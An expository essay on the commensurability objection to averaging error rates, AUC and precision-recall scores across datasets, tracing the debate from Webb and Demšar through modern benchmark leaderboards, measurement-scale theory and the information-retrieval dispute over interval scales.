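# Averaging AUC, precision-recall and error rates across datasets, and the commensurability objection

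## The objection to averaging scores across datasets

Machine learning researchers usually compare models by scoring them on several datasets. A dataset here means one test set with its own metric; papers also call these tasks, domains or subjects. A model can be a trained classifier, a learning algorithm that researchers train from scratch on each dataset, or a language model. The results form a score matrix, with one row per model and one column per dataset. Twenty models on fifty datasets produce a thousand scores and no obvious ranking, so researchers commonly average each row and rank the models by their averages.

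Averaging scores across datasets assumes that the scores are commensurable, meaning they share a unit, so equal differences on two datasets count as equal amounts of performance. The commensurability objection is that this assumption may be false. Lengths in centimetres are commensurable, but it is much less clear that a percentage point of error on a tumour dataset is worth the same as one on a spam dataset. If it is not, the average may rank the wrong model first.

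### The metrics

Take a model that screens 100 patients for a disease that 20 of them have. A confusion matrix counts the four possible outcomes:

| | Model flags the patient | Model clears the patient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient is sick | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Patient is healthy | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The error rate is the share of examples the model gets wrong. Here it misses 4 patients and raises 8 false alarms out of 100 examples, so its error rate is 12%. Accuracy is one minus the error rate, or 88%. Prevalence, written π, is the share of positive examples, which is 20% here. A useless model that cleared everybody would have an error rate of 20%, so 12% is less impressive than it sounds.

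Recall is the share of sick patients that the model flags, 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged patients who are sick, 16 of 24, or 67%.

All of these numbers except prevalence depend on a threshold. Most classifiers give each example a score, and the user decides how high the score must be to count as positive. With a lower threshold, the model catches more sick patients but also flags more healthy ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients that the model flags (8 of 80, or 10%, in the table).

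AUC, the area under the ROC curve, equals the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. The 20 sick and 80 healthy patients make 1,600 pairs. If the model gives only two scores, "flag" and "clear", it puts 16 × 72 = 1,152 pairs in the right order, ties on 416 and gets 32 backwards. Its AUC is therefore (1,152 + 208) / 1,600 = 0.85, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

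The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over the same thresholds, and AUPRC is the area under it. Many authors approximate this area by average precision, which weights each precision by the recall it adds. The screening model reaches a recall of 0.8 at a precision of 0.67. It gains the remaining 0.2 only by flagging everyone, at a precision of 0.2, so its average precision is about 0.57. Random guessing scores roughly the prevalence, 0.2, because about 20% of any random group of these patients are sick. The score that random guessing gets on a dataset is called the chance level, which changes with prevalence for AUPRC but is the same on every dataset for AUC.

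### Macro-averages and micro-averages

Suppose a learning algorithm, A, produced the screening model, and researchers also train A to sort email and test it on 1,000 messages. They run a rival algorithm, B, through both tests.

| | Clinic error (100 patients) | Email error (1,000 messages) | Macro-average | Micro-average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 4% | 8.0% | 4.7% |
| B | 8% | 6% | 7.0% | 6.2% |

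A macro-average is the mean of the per-dataset scores, so each dataset counts equally. A micro-average pools the examples, so each example counts equally. In the pooled data, A makes 12 + 40 = 52 mistakes on 1,100 examples. The same four error rates give B the better macro-average and A the better micro-average.

Weighting datasets equally can be very different from weighting them by size. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine English language-understanding tasks and ranks systems on an online leaderboard by their macro-average. The largest test set has 391,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, and the smallest has 146 pronoun puzzles. Weighting by examples would give the Quora pairs about 92% of the total weight, whereas the macro-average gives a single pronoun puzzle about as much weight as 2,700 Quora pairs.

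### Webb's doubt and Demšar's two complaints

The usual wording of the objection goes back to Webb (2000), *MultiBoosting*, which introduced a way of combining many decision trees into one classifier. Webb tested the method on a large selection of datasets from the public UCI repository and reported that it had lower error than either of two established methods significantly more often than the reverse. Counting wins this way doesn't require error rates to be comparable across datasets. Webb was wary of averaging them, writing that "it is debatable whether error rates in different domains are commensurable", and therefore whether their average means very much.

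B leads A by 4 points at the clinic and trails by 2 on email. The macro-average counts these points equally, so it puts B ahead. If an email point is worth more than twice a clinic point, A should be ahead. The micro-average counts an email point as ten clinic points, because there are ten times as many messages. Each average therefore assumes how much a point on one dataset is worth relative to a point on the other, and we can't tell from the four percentages whether that assumption is right. The order of two models stays the same under every such assumption only when one of them is at least as good on every dataset.

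Six years later Demšar (2006) reviewed the statistical tests that researchers use to compare classifiers, and recommended tests based on ranks, in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*. Demšar quoted Webb's remark and went further, writing that averages are meaningless if results on different datasets are not comparable. The passage gives no separate argument that error rates are incomparable, and Webb had only called the matter debatable.

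Demšar also objects that averages are sensitive to outliers, which readers tend to confuse with the objection about units. An excellent result on one dataset can make up for poor results elsewhere, and a total failure on one can outweigh fair results on most of the others. If A beats B by one point on nine datasets and loses by ten points on the tenth, the average favours B by a tenth of a point.

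The complaint about outliers applies even when the unit is undisputed. If the ten scores are all costs in euros, B is cheaper in total, and somebody who still prefers A is stating a preference about how performance should be spread across datasets. Demšar partly concedes this, allowing that one may sometimes want large results to compensate for small ones, but holds that in general people probably prefer classifiers that do well on as many problems as possible. That is a judgement about users' needs, and a bank adding up its fraud losses could reasonably disagree. The complaint about units is more fundamental, because without an answer to it nobody can say what the total measures.

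Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, treats the average as an expected value, in which the evaluator weights each problem's score by how probable the problem is and sums the results. This gives the mean a clear meaning, provided that the scores are commensurate. If one problem's scores run from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 10,000, the second will dominate the sum, which Hernández-Orallo says is not necessarily wrong if both are in the same unit, such as euros. Without a shared unit, the evaluator has to normalise the scores first, which Hernández-Orallo thinks is possible "to some extent". The probabilities don't make the scores commensurate, because they express how often a problem comes up and not what a point on it is worth. *Who is the Winning Algorithm?* (2026) also gives the risk of one dataset dominating another as a reason to average ranks instead of raw scores.

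Error rates, AUC and AUPRC all lie between 0 and 1, so averaging them never combines a score of 1 with a score of 10,000. Webb was concerned with a harder case, in which the numbers look alike but may still represent different amounts.

### Related datasets

Demšar treats comparisons on related problems, such as medical databases on one disease from different institutions or text-mining problems with similar properties, as a separate case. The likely reasoning is that a missed case at one hospital harms a patient about as much as a missed case at another, doctors use the predictions similarly, and the examples in the datasets are of one kind. An exchange rate of one to one is then a sensible guess.

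The article does not discuss the limits of this exception. It includes no test for how related the datasets must be, so each author has to judge. The same disease can also be common at a specialist clinic and rare at a general hospital, and any score that depends on prevalence will then differ between the two even if the model treats every patient identically. Even when the datasets are related, an outlier, such as a hospital with badly recorded data, can still determine the average.

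### The survey of conference papers

Demšar surveyed the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) from 1999 to 2003 and found that 174 of 491 papers compared at least two classifiers. Each year, 58% to 80% of these papers used accuracy alone, and 0% to 13% used AUC. The share that averaged scores over the datasets was 0%, 4%, 6%, 0% and 10% in the five successive years, or roughly nine papers in all. Because averages were so rare, Demšar concluded that one can assume "the community generally finds them meaningless".

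The rest of the same survey makes that inference hard to accept. Most of the papers made no formal overall comparison. Between 26% and 53% did each year, about 73 papers in all. An author who only prints a table has expressed no opinion about averages. Demšar also did not record informal remarks about overall performance, where an author might well have had an average in mind.

Other methods were nearly as rare. Plain counts of wins, ties and losses appeared in 0 to 9% of the relevant papers each year, again somewhere between nine and ten papers. By the reasoning that Demšar applied to averages, the community found win counts meaningless too, yet the article calls counting wins a popular method. (Counts of statistically significant wins were more frequent, in 4 to 16% of papers a year.)

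The strongest evidence against the inference is the use of the paired t-test over several datasets, which Demšar describes as common. The test checks whether the average difference between two classifiers is distinguishable from zero. That average equals the difference between the classifiers' average scores, so the test requires commensurable scores just as much as a plain average does, as Demšar points out in criticizing it. Researchers who ran the test either did not believe that averages were meaningless or had not noticed that they were computing them.

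Hernández-Orallo does support Demšar, reporting that averaging over several datasets is not very common in machine learning because of a "general belief" that the results are not commensurate. This is direct evidence of a norm, whereas the survey shows only that averages were rare at ICML around 2000, not why. But Hernández-Orallo was writing eight years after Demšar's article, which may have helped to create the belief.

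### How practice reversed

Averages are no longer rare. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) calls the arithmetic mean the default across many prominent suites, including GLUE, its harder successor SuperGLUE, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. It adds that critics have attacked the mean for its sensitivity to outliers and for combining scores whose improvements may not be comparable, which are Demšar's two complaints almost word for word. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay et al., 2021) had already described averaging as the most common way to combine the scores in a suite.

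Leaderboards probably explain much of the change. An author can publish a table of results and let readers weigh the columns, but a public ranking needs one number per entry. GLUE's website shows the score on every task and ranks systems by their macro-average. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests commercial language models, publishes an Intelligence Index whose current version combines nine evaluations. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* assigns a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. These weights are explicitly chosen exchange rates between scores, which most averages lack.

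Gordienko and colleagues recount that HELM, a Stanford project that evaluates language models, first ranked models by mean win rate, the share of other models that a model beats on a dataset, averaged over datasets. Its designers chose this because the datasets used different metrics, and averaging scores on different scales is problematic. In 2025 a newer HELM leaderboard switched to the mean score, partly because a model's win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) also uses a mean score to pick its best open-weights model, which scored 0.786.

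People also treat averages as quantities, which requires stronger assumptions than using them to rank systems. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured how well non-experts do on GLUE. The best systems' average had risen from 70.0 at the benchmark's launch to 83.9 in about a year. The human average was 87.1, and Nangia and Bowman called the remaining headroom "quite limited". That judgment treats the 3.2-point gap between machine and human as a meaningful amount. But people clearly outperformed the best system on six of the nine tasks, so the gap varied a good deal from task to task, and the average doesn't show where it lay.

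Benchmark suites that average scores across datasets differ in how comparable those scores are. GLUE's are hard to compare because its macro-average combines accuracy, F1 (a score that balances precision and recall) and correlation coefficients. Uninformed guessing scores 0 on its grammar task, where the metric runs from −1 to 1, but 50% on a balanced two-way task scored by accuracy. Where a task has two metrics, Wang and colleagues average those before computing the overall mean.

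Averaging seems much easier to justify on MMLU, where every subject has the same metric, question format and random baseline of 25%. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), the accuracy of the language model GPT-3 ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry. The shared baseline does not show that a point gained in one of these subjects equals a point gained in the other.

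People also use the word "average" loosely with MMLU. Hendrycks and colleagues computed accuracy across all examples and tasks and called the result "average weighted accuracy", which seems to mean a micro-average over the 14,079 test questions. Gordienko and colleagues treat each of the 57 subjects as one dataset and take the plain mean, a macro-average. The two figures should be fairly close, since every subject has at least 100 questions and a typical one has a couple of hundred, but two closely matched models could still rank in a different order under each.

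Dehghani and colleagues tested how far a ranking by averages depends on the choice of datasets. They recomputed the mean scores of more than 55 models for every possible subset of the eight SuperGLUE tasks. Across the 70 subsets of four tasks, six different models came first, and most subsets gave a different top three. This is a reason not to read too much into any one suite, but it does not settle whether the scores share a common unit. Even if they did, the ranking would change between subsets if the models had different strengths.

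More recent evidence on outliers comes from *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026), which compared the top models on each of ten public leaderboards in pairs and tested whether the model with the higher mean score also passed three checks. It had to win on more than 60% of the datasets, have an average lead of more than 0.2 standard deviations of the per-dataset differences, and keep its lead when the datasets most favourable to it, up to a fifth of the total, were removed. In more than half of the comparisons, the model with the higher mean failed at least one check. On HELM's version of MMLU, failures were most frequent among the top ten models, and the failure rate was nearly the same with 7 subjects as with all 57.

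Oh attributes many of the gains to outlier datasets. The removal check alone cannot establish this, because a narrow lead can fail it without any outlier. If A beats B by one point on six datasets and loses by one point on four, removing two of A's wins leaves a tie, so the lead counts as fragile. The figures do show that a method with a higher mean often has no consistent advantage, which is reason enough to distrust a ranking of close competitors.

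None of this settles whether the objection is right. That researchers average scores today is no better evidence for the practice than its rarity around 2000 was against it. The first question is how much the value of a point of error, AUC or AUPRC can vary between datasets, and the answer may differ by metric. The second is whether rescaled scores, ranks and paired tests, fitted ability scales or separate reporting avoid the problem, or only replace the assumption behind averaging with one that is equally hard to defend.

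## What an average error rate assumes

Differences in difficulty between datasets don't make average error rates less useful for comparing models. The average may seem to mix unlike things when a good model gets 1% of the examples wrong on one dataset and 30% wrong on another, but the comparison between models is still sound.

Write a₁ and a₂ for model A's error rates on datasets 1 and 2, write b₁ and b₂ for model B's, and continue up to dataset N. Then:

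mean error of A − mean error of B = [(a₁ − b₁) + (a₂ − b₂) + … + (a_N − b_N)] / N

The difference between two models' average error rates equals the average of their differences on each dataset. If dataset 2 becomes harder and a₂ and b₂ both rise by ten points, a₂ − b₂ stays the same. Any offset that all the models share on a dataset cancels in this way. The cancellation requires every model to be scored on every dataset, because a model that skipped the hardest one gets a misleadingly low average error rate.

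Differences between datasets in what a point of error is worth do not cancel when we compare two models' averages. Suppose that what we care about on dataset 1 is α₁ + β₁ × error, where α₁ is an offset and β₁ is the value of a point of error, and likewise for the other datasets. Subtracting one model's average from the other's removes every α, but each β still multiplies the gap on its dataset. Ranking models by average error therefore assumes that the datasets share a unit, meaning that their β's are equal, and it is sound under that assumption even if the α's differ.

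### One table with two winners

Take a new pair of models, A and B, and two datasets.

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Mean | Mean if dataset 1 counts three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 30% | 15.5% | 8.25% |
| B | 2% | 28% | 15.0% | 8.50% |
| A minus B | −1 | +2 | +0.5 | −0.25 |

Suppose classifier A errs on 1% of dataset 1 and 30% of dataset 2, while classifier B errs on 2% and 28%. B has the lower mean error rate. If a percentage point of error on dataset 1 is worth w points on dataset 2, A's total is w + 30 and B's is 2w + 28, so A has the lower total when w is greater than 2. This threshold depends only on the differences between the classifiers' error rates, so it would still be 2 if A and B had erred on 21% and 22% of dataset 1.

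Many readers will feel that A deserves to win, because it makes half as many mistakes as B on dataset 1, while B makes only a fifteenth fewer than A on dataset 2. A geometric mean, which compares proportions, also puts A first. Preferring A for this reason is reasonable, but it depends on a choice of units in which a point of error counts for more when few errors are left.

With more datasets, we can find how unequal the units can be before the lead reverses by dividing the leader's total winning margin by its total losing margin, both in points. The lead is safe as long as no dataset's point is worth more than that ratio times another's, because in the worst case every win has the smallest unit and every loss has the largest. The ratio for B is 2. For a model that loses by one point on nine datasets and wins by ten on the tenth, it is 10/9, so units only about 11% apart could reverse the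 order.

Some leads are much harder to reverse. Demšar compared two versions of C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, on 14 datasets. One version tuned the minimum number of training examples per leaf. The scores are AUCs, but the arithmetic is the same. The tuned version scored higher on ten datasets by a total of 0.230, lower on two by a total of 0.013, and tied on two. A point of AUC would have to count about 18 times as much on one dataset as on another before the untuned version could come out ahead.

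### Why a point can be worth more on one dataset

A point of error can represent different amounts of knowledge on different datasets, partly because the number of classes varies. Guessing gives an error rate of 50% on a balanced two-class dataset and 90% on one with ten equally common classes. If a model knows the answers to some of the examples and guesses the rest, its error rate is the share it doesn't know times the error rate of guessing. To cut its error by one point, it has to learn the answers to another 2% of the examples on the two-class dataset, but only 1.1% on the ten-class one. A point of error therefore represents 1.8 times as much knowledge on the two-class dataset. Real models also have partial knowledge of some examples, so 1.8 is only a rough figure.

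Class imbalance has a similar effect because it changes the error rate of guessing, which also depends on how guessing is defined. *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) lists three baselines from earlier work: picking either class with equal probability, picking at random in the observed proportions, and always picking the larger class. On a dataset that is 99% one class, these give error rates of 50%, about 2% and 1%.

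Wrong labels shrink the unit. Suppose annotators flipped 25% of the labels in a two-class dataset at random. Even a perfect model would then have a measured error rate of about 25%, and in general

measured error = 25% + 0.5 × true error

provided that the model's own mistakes are unrelated to the flips. The 25% is a shared offset and cancels. The 0.5 does not, so every real difference between models shows up at half its size. If dataset 2 in the table had this much noise, the measured 30% and 28% would correspond to true error rates of 10% and 6%. B's lead there would be four points, and A would need a point on dataset 1 to be worth more than four true points on dataset 2. Dataset 1 cannot have much random noise, because A got only 1% of it wrong. (If the mislabelling is systematic and the training data share it, a model can learn the wrong labels and beat the cap.)

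A model with 2% error can improve by at most two points, and those points may be the hardest to gain. This is a fair argument for giving them more weight in an average meant to measure skill or research progress. It doesn't apply to an average meant to measure the cost of mistakes, because removing one mistake per hundred saves the same money at 2% error as at 30%.

The most serious inequality between errors is that some have worse consequences than others. A false alarm and a missed tumour both count as one error, but Hand and colleagues contend that for most problems one kind of mistake is more serious than the other. They cite a meta-analysis in which about 97% of the reported performance results were error rates.

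Prevalence determines how much each kind of error counts toward the error rate, which equals the prevalence times the share of positives missed, plus the proportion of negatives times the share of negatives wrongly flagged. One percentage point of error can mean missing one sick patient in twenty at a clinic where 20% of patients are sick, or missing every sick patient at a clinic where 1% are.

Unequal costs can also make a percentage point of error vary in value within a single dataset. The screening model in the clinic example missed 4 patients and raised 8 false alarms, an error rate of 12%. A model that missed 8 and raised 4 false alarms would have the same error rate. Hand and colleagues define a weighted error rate that gives misses a weight k and false alarms a weight 1 − k. With k = 0.9, the first model scores 4.4% and the second 7.6%. No exchange rate between datasets can fix this,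 because the two models have the same error rate on the same patients. The evaluator has to replace the error rate with a score that includes the costs.

### Which datasets decide the ranking

A macro-average gives every dataset the same weight, but datasets on which the models differ more have more influence on the ranking. Each of the N datasets adds the difference between two models' scores on it, divided by N, to the gap between their averages. If all the models score within a tenth of a point of each other on a dataset, it has almost no effect on the ranking, even if it matters most to users. A dataset on which the models are spread over thirty points can decide the ranking alone. In Demšar's C4.5 comparison, 3 of the 14 datasets supplied 62% of the tuned version's total gain, though nobody had picked them out as the most important.

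This affects where developers put their effort. Gordienko and colleagues work out the fewest datasets a developer must train on to top a leaderboard that ranks by the mean. The developer starts with the dataset where training could raise the model's score most, then moves to the next, until the gains add up to the number of datasets times the model's deficit in the mean. A model that trails the leader by half a point on average across MMLU's 57 subjects needs to gain 28.5 points in total. If it could gain 30 points in one subject, it would not need to improve in the other 56.

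The same problem exists among the questions inside a dataset. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) model benchmarking as a principal-agent game, in which one party sets a reward and another decides where to put its effort. They find that the harm from a badly weighted benchmark depends on three properties of each question that a uniform average ignores: how well it matches what people value, how easily developers can improve on it, and how much performance on it varies.

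Other formulas concentrate the influence further. SWE-fficiency, a benchmark that tests how much coding agents speed up software, combines 498 tasks with a harmonic mean, so each task contributes the reciprocal of its speedup score. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that the 10 worst tasks accounted for 58.5% to 82.8% of the total, depending on the submission. The paper accepts that penalising severe slowdowns is reasonable. But a difference in rank may reflect performance across the whole benchmark or a few near-total failures, and the final score doesn't show which.

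Even the number of datasets is partly arbitrary. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which fits one model to scores from many benchmarks, acknowledges that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would effectively double its weight without changing the questions. A macro-average has the same defect. It counts MMLU 57 times if each subject is treated as a separate dataset, but only once if the whole benchmark is treated as one.

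*HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that simulate participants in human studies, defends giving its studies equal weight. Meta-analysts usually give more weight to more precise studies because they assume that all the studies estimate one underlying quantity. The paper argues that the tasks in a benchmark are distinct, so with precision weights a large study could hide an agent's failure on smaller but equally critical ones. Developers could also raise a study's weight by generating more simulated participants. These are good reasons to reject precision weights, but they don't show that a point on one study is worth as much as a point on another. The paper assumes that the studies are "equally critical".

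Oh acknowledges that a small standardised lead may come from datasets with different scales or from a negligible improvement, and that the diagnostic checks do not distinguish the two. Distinguishing them requires information about units that is not in the score matrix.

### The mean as an expected loss

A macro-averaged error rate is always the probability that the model gets a random example from a randomly chosen dataset wrong. Hand and colleagues class the error rate as a measure with a real-world meaning for this reason, and contrast it with F1, which is not the probability of any event. GLUE's average mixes different metrics, so it doesn't have this interpretation.

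The probability is well defined, but it only matters to somebody whose situation resembles the lottery. Suppose a company uses a model on 100 contracts and 400 emails a day, with the error rates in the table for dataset 1 (contracts) and dataset 2 (emails). A contract mistake costs €900 and an email mistake costs €100. A makes 1 contract mistake and 120 email mistakes a day, which cost €12,900. B makes 2 and 112, which cost €13,000. A is cheaper, although B has the better average. If a contract mistake cost €700 instead, B would be cheaper, at €12,600 compared with €12,700 for A.

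Error rates can be converted to a common unit, which fully answers the commensurability objection. A company can multiply a model's error rate on each task by how often the task comes up and what a mistake costs, then add the results to get a total in euros. The plain macro-average is only sure to rank models in the same order as this total if frequency times cost is the same for every dataset.

Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *VOTE'N'RANK*, share Demšar's doubt that a good result on one task can make up for a bad one on another. They add that the benefits from each task can be summed only if they are measurable and comparable. A company that counts its benefits in euros meets this condition, but the calculation also assumes that a hundred mistakes cost a hundred times as much as one. That assumption fails if, for example, a regulator closes the business after the third bad contract.

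Users of a public leaderboard differ in how much errors on each dataset matter to them. One could still defend equal weights if there is no reason to think that a percentage point of error matters more on the datasets where A wins than on those where B wins. Unequal units then add noise to the comparison without favouring either model, and the plain mean is a fair guess.

That defence is better than it looks, but it has two weaknesses. First, the value of a point of error may well be related to which method wins. This happens in the table if a point is worth more near zero error, where A has its advantage. Second, not knowing what a point is worth is no reason to prefer the plain mean to other averages. Somebody equally ignorant about the value of a proportional reduction in errors could use the same argument to average logarithms, and would rank A first.

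### The mean as an estimate for a population of datasets

The other way to give the average a purpose is to treat the datasets as a sample. A researcher who tests a learning algorithm on 14 datasets usually wants to know how it will do on datasets in general. If the 14 are a random sample from some population, the algorithm's mean error on them estimates its mean error across the population, and the spread between datasets indicates how far off the estimate may be.

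Demšar's statistical advice rests on this idea. The sample size is the number of datasets, which can be as small as five and is usually well below 30. Demšar writes that running the algorithms on many datasets "naturally gives a sample of independent measurements", but does not say what population the sample comes from. The 14 datasets in the C4.5 comparison all come from the UCI repository, which holds what people happened to donate, and two of them are on breast cancer.

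The Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB) has a clearer target. According to Dehghani and colleagues, it defines a model's score as its expected performance over a distribution of tasks that includes those a human can solve from visual input alone. VTAB approximates this with 19 tasks in three groups: ordinary photographs, images from specialist equipment such as satellites and microscopes, and tests of scene structure. But there is no list of all visual tasks to draw 19 from at random. The tasks are mostly existing datasets, so their average estimates the mean for a population in which datasets of these kinds are as common as they are in the suite.

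Dehghani and colleagues also describe how datasets become standard, and little of the process resembles random sampling. Some datasets first appear as examples in papers proposing new methods. Others become popular because an influential paper used them. Researchers in recommender systems and reinforcement learning often have more freedom to choose their tasks, so they can fit the benchmark to the model. Researchers also lose interest in a dataset once models have solved it, so the datasets in use at any time tend to be those on which models can still improve. When the choice of datasets is related to the results, adding more datasets chosen the same way does not remove the bias.

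Some averages do come from a random sample. If a hospital group with 400 sites picks 20 at random and tests a screening model at each, the average error across the 20 estimates the average across the 400, with each site counting equally. The group can list all its sites, and a site is a natural unit, whereas what counts as one dataset may depend on how somebody divided up the files. GLUE, MMLU and the UCI collection are not samples of this kind, so a confidence interval around their averages describes the results of repeating a hypothetical random draw.

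### Scales of measurement

The question of when averaging makes sense is older than machine learning, and most arguments about it go back to *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946). Stevens, a Harvard psychologist, was responding to a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that had debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured. The members could not agree, mainly because they disagreed about what measurement is. Stevens proposed four kinds of scale, which differ in how the numbers can be changed without losing information.

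| Scale | Example | Changes that preserve the scale | Suitable summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football shirts | Any relabelling that keeps different things different | Most common value |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Anything that keeps the order, such as squaring positive values | Median, percentiles |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | Mean, standard deviation |
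| Ratio | Length | Multiplying by a positive constant | All of these, and ratios |

A summary suits a scale if the comparisons it gives stay the same under any change the scale permits. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021), in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*, give an example using the European legal grades for sparkling wine, which run from *pas dosé* to *doux* by sugar content. They number each grade by its maximum sugar. One winery's five bottles score 6, 6, 12, 17 and 32, and another's score 3, 3, 3, 12 and 50. The first winery has the higher mean, 14.6 against 14.2. Squaring the numbers keeps the grades in the same order, but the second winery then has the higher mean, 534.2 against 305.8. The first winery has the higher median both times. If only the order of the grades matters, the comparison of means depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

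An average across datasets can mislead even when the scores on each dataset form an interval scale. Suppose a table lists one year's temperatures as 20 °C in Rome and 50 °F in Oslo, and the next year's as 21 °C and 49 °F. The numbers add up to 70 in both years, but Rome warmed by a full Celsius degree and Oslo cooled by only a little over half of one, so the second year was warmer on average. Celsius and Fahrenheit are both interval scales, and their different zeros cancel when the years are compared. The sum misleads because their degrees differ in size.

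Stevens was more relaxed about averaging ordinal data than some of his later followers. He wrote that most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal and that, strictly speaking, means "ought not" to be used with them. But he noted that using them often led to fruitful results, and he saw no good purpose in outlawing the practice. He wrote that the error in such a mean depends on how unequal the scale's intervals are.

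Lord (1953), in *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*, replied with a parable. A retired professor sells shirt numbers from a vending machine. The professor hears that somebody has tampered with it, and the freshman team, which has bought 1,600 numbers, complains that they are too low. The professor believes that nobody may average shirt numbers because they are only names, but a statistician averages them anyway. The numbers originally put in the machine had a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0. The freshmen's mean is 50.3, which is ten standard errors lower. A random sample would have less than a 1% chance of a gap that large, whatever the distribution. When the professor protests, the statistician answers that "the numbers don't remember where they came from". The professor then draws more than a billion random samples, and only two have means as far from the population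 mean as the freshmen's.

Lord's story shows that arithmetic on nominal numbers can answer a real question. Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, explain why in a way that largely defends Stevens. The professor wants to know how far the machine is biased towards low numbers, and the mean measures that bias on an interval scale, even though the numbers only identify the players. They also point out that Lord agreed, in a much less cited 1954 follow-up, that methods based on order are the right choice for an unambiguous conclusion about a property that one can only measure ordinally.

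The same numbers can therefore be on different scales for different questions. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, used this fact to argue against Stevens's classification, which they considered unsuitable as a guide for statistical software. Zand Scholten and Borsboom agree that the scale depends on the question, but they don't think this counts against the classification. They argue that researchers should decide which property they want to learn about and then ask what scale the numbers have for that property. As a count of mistakes per hundred examples, the error rate is on a ratio scale, and 4% is twice 2%. As a measure of a model's ability, it may be only ordinal, because nothing guarantees that going from 30% to 28% takes as much extra ability as going from 3% to 1%.

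### The dispute in information retrieval

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, have debated this question in more detail than machine learning researchers have. They test a search system on many topics, which correspond to datasets, then score the list of results for each topic and average the scores. One common score is reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first relevant document is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. Fuhr objected to averaging it because the score drops as much between first and second place as between second place and finding nothing relevant.

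Ferrante and colleagues argue that most popular retrieval scores are not on interval scales, so decades of averages and significance tests may have been improper. They propose listing every possible sequence of results, sorting the sequences by the score in question, and replacing each score with its position in the sorted list, which makes the new values equally spaced. When they recomputed results on several standard test collections, the order of the averages often changed, as did an average of 25% of the decisions about which systems differ significantly.

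Moffat (2022) disagrees, arguing in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* that an unevenly spaced scale is legitimate if there is an outside reason for each value. In Moffat's example, a university pays its four grades of professor $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. The steps are unequal, but the average salary is meaningful because the university pays those sums. Similarly, if a search company found that its users valued a list at 1 cent, half a cent or a third of a cent when the first relevant result appeared first, second or third, reciprocal rank would be the right number to average. Moffat adds that a $50 rise may satisfy a junior professor as much as a $100 rise satisfies a colleague one grade up, but satisfaction is a different attribute from salary and needs its own numbers.

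In *Response to Moffat's Comment* (2022), Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr insist that equal spacing is part of the definition of an interval scale. They rely on an axiom called solvability, which requires that for any two unequal gaps, some object marks off the smaller gap inside the larger one. The salaries fail this test if the objects are the four grades. The gap from $850 to $1,000 is larger than the gap from $700 to $750, so there would have to be a grade paid $950, and there isn't one. If the objects are sums of money, the salaries pass, because $950 exists whether or not anybody earns it. So this part of the disagreement depends largely on which objects each side has in mind. *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data* (2023) continues the case for reciprocal rank.

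The experiments by Ferrante and colleagues show that the spacing of the values matters in practice, since a quarter of the significance decisions depended on it, but they don't show that equal spacing is correct. The steps are equal because of how the method numbers the possible lists, and nobody has shown that users gain equally from each step. The 2022 reply accepts that the procedure is not meant to make a score a more defensible measure of usefulness. Moffat shows that a mean needs no equal spacing when the values are amounts of something real, but whoever chose the values then has to justify them. The search company is invented, so the example is not evidence that real users value results in those proportions.

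The reply comes closest to the commensurability objection when it discusses topics with different numbers of relevant documents. Ferrante and colleagues hold that a score whose formula includes that number is on a different scale for every topic, so averaging it over topics is like adding length to mass. Moffat answers that every score measures usefulness to a user and that all scores lie on one number line. Whether that is true depends on the users, and neither the axioms nor the experiments can settle it.

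The error rate meets the equal-spacing requirement more easily than reciprocal rank does. On a test set of n examples it changes in equal steps of 1/n, so it satisfies the requirement within a dataset as a count of mistakes. AUC's steps are less regular. Across datasets, the relevant requirement is Moffat's condition that someone give a reason for treating a mistake on one dataset as equal to a mistake on another, which the company with its contracts and emails can do.

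Where there is no such reason, Robertson, whom Ferrante and colleagues discuss, suggested applying different order-preserving transformations to the scores to see whether the conclusion changes. A conclusion that changes easily depends on the assumption about intervals. In the table at the start of this section, squaring the error rates leaves B ahead, with a total of 788 to A's 901, but taking square roots puts A ahead, with 6.48 to B's 6.71.

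## AUC across datasets

An average of AUCs looks easier to defend than an average of error rates, because random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1 on every dataset, whatever the prevalence. The screening model from the clinic example has an AUC of 0.85. Suppose it performs as well on both the sick and the healthy at a hospital where only 2% of patients are sick as it did in the clinic. Its precision falls from 67% to 14%, but its AUC stays at 0.85, because AUC compares sick patients with healthy ones and doesn't depend on how many there are of each.

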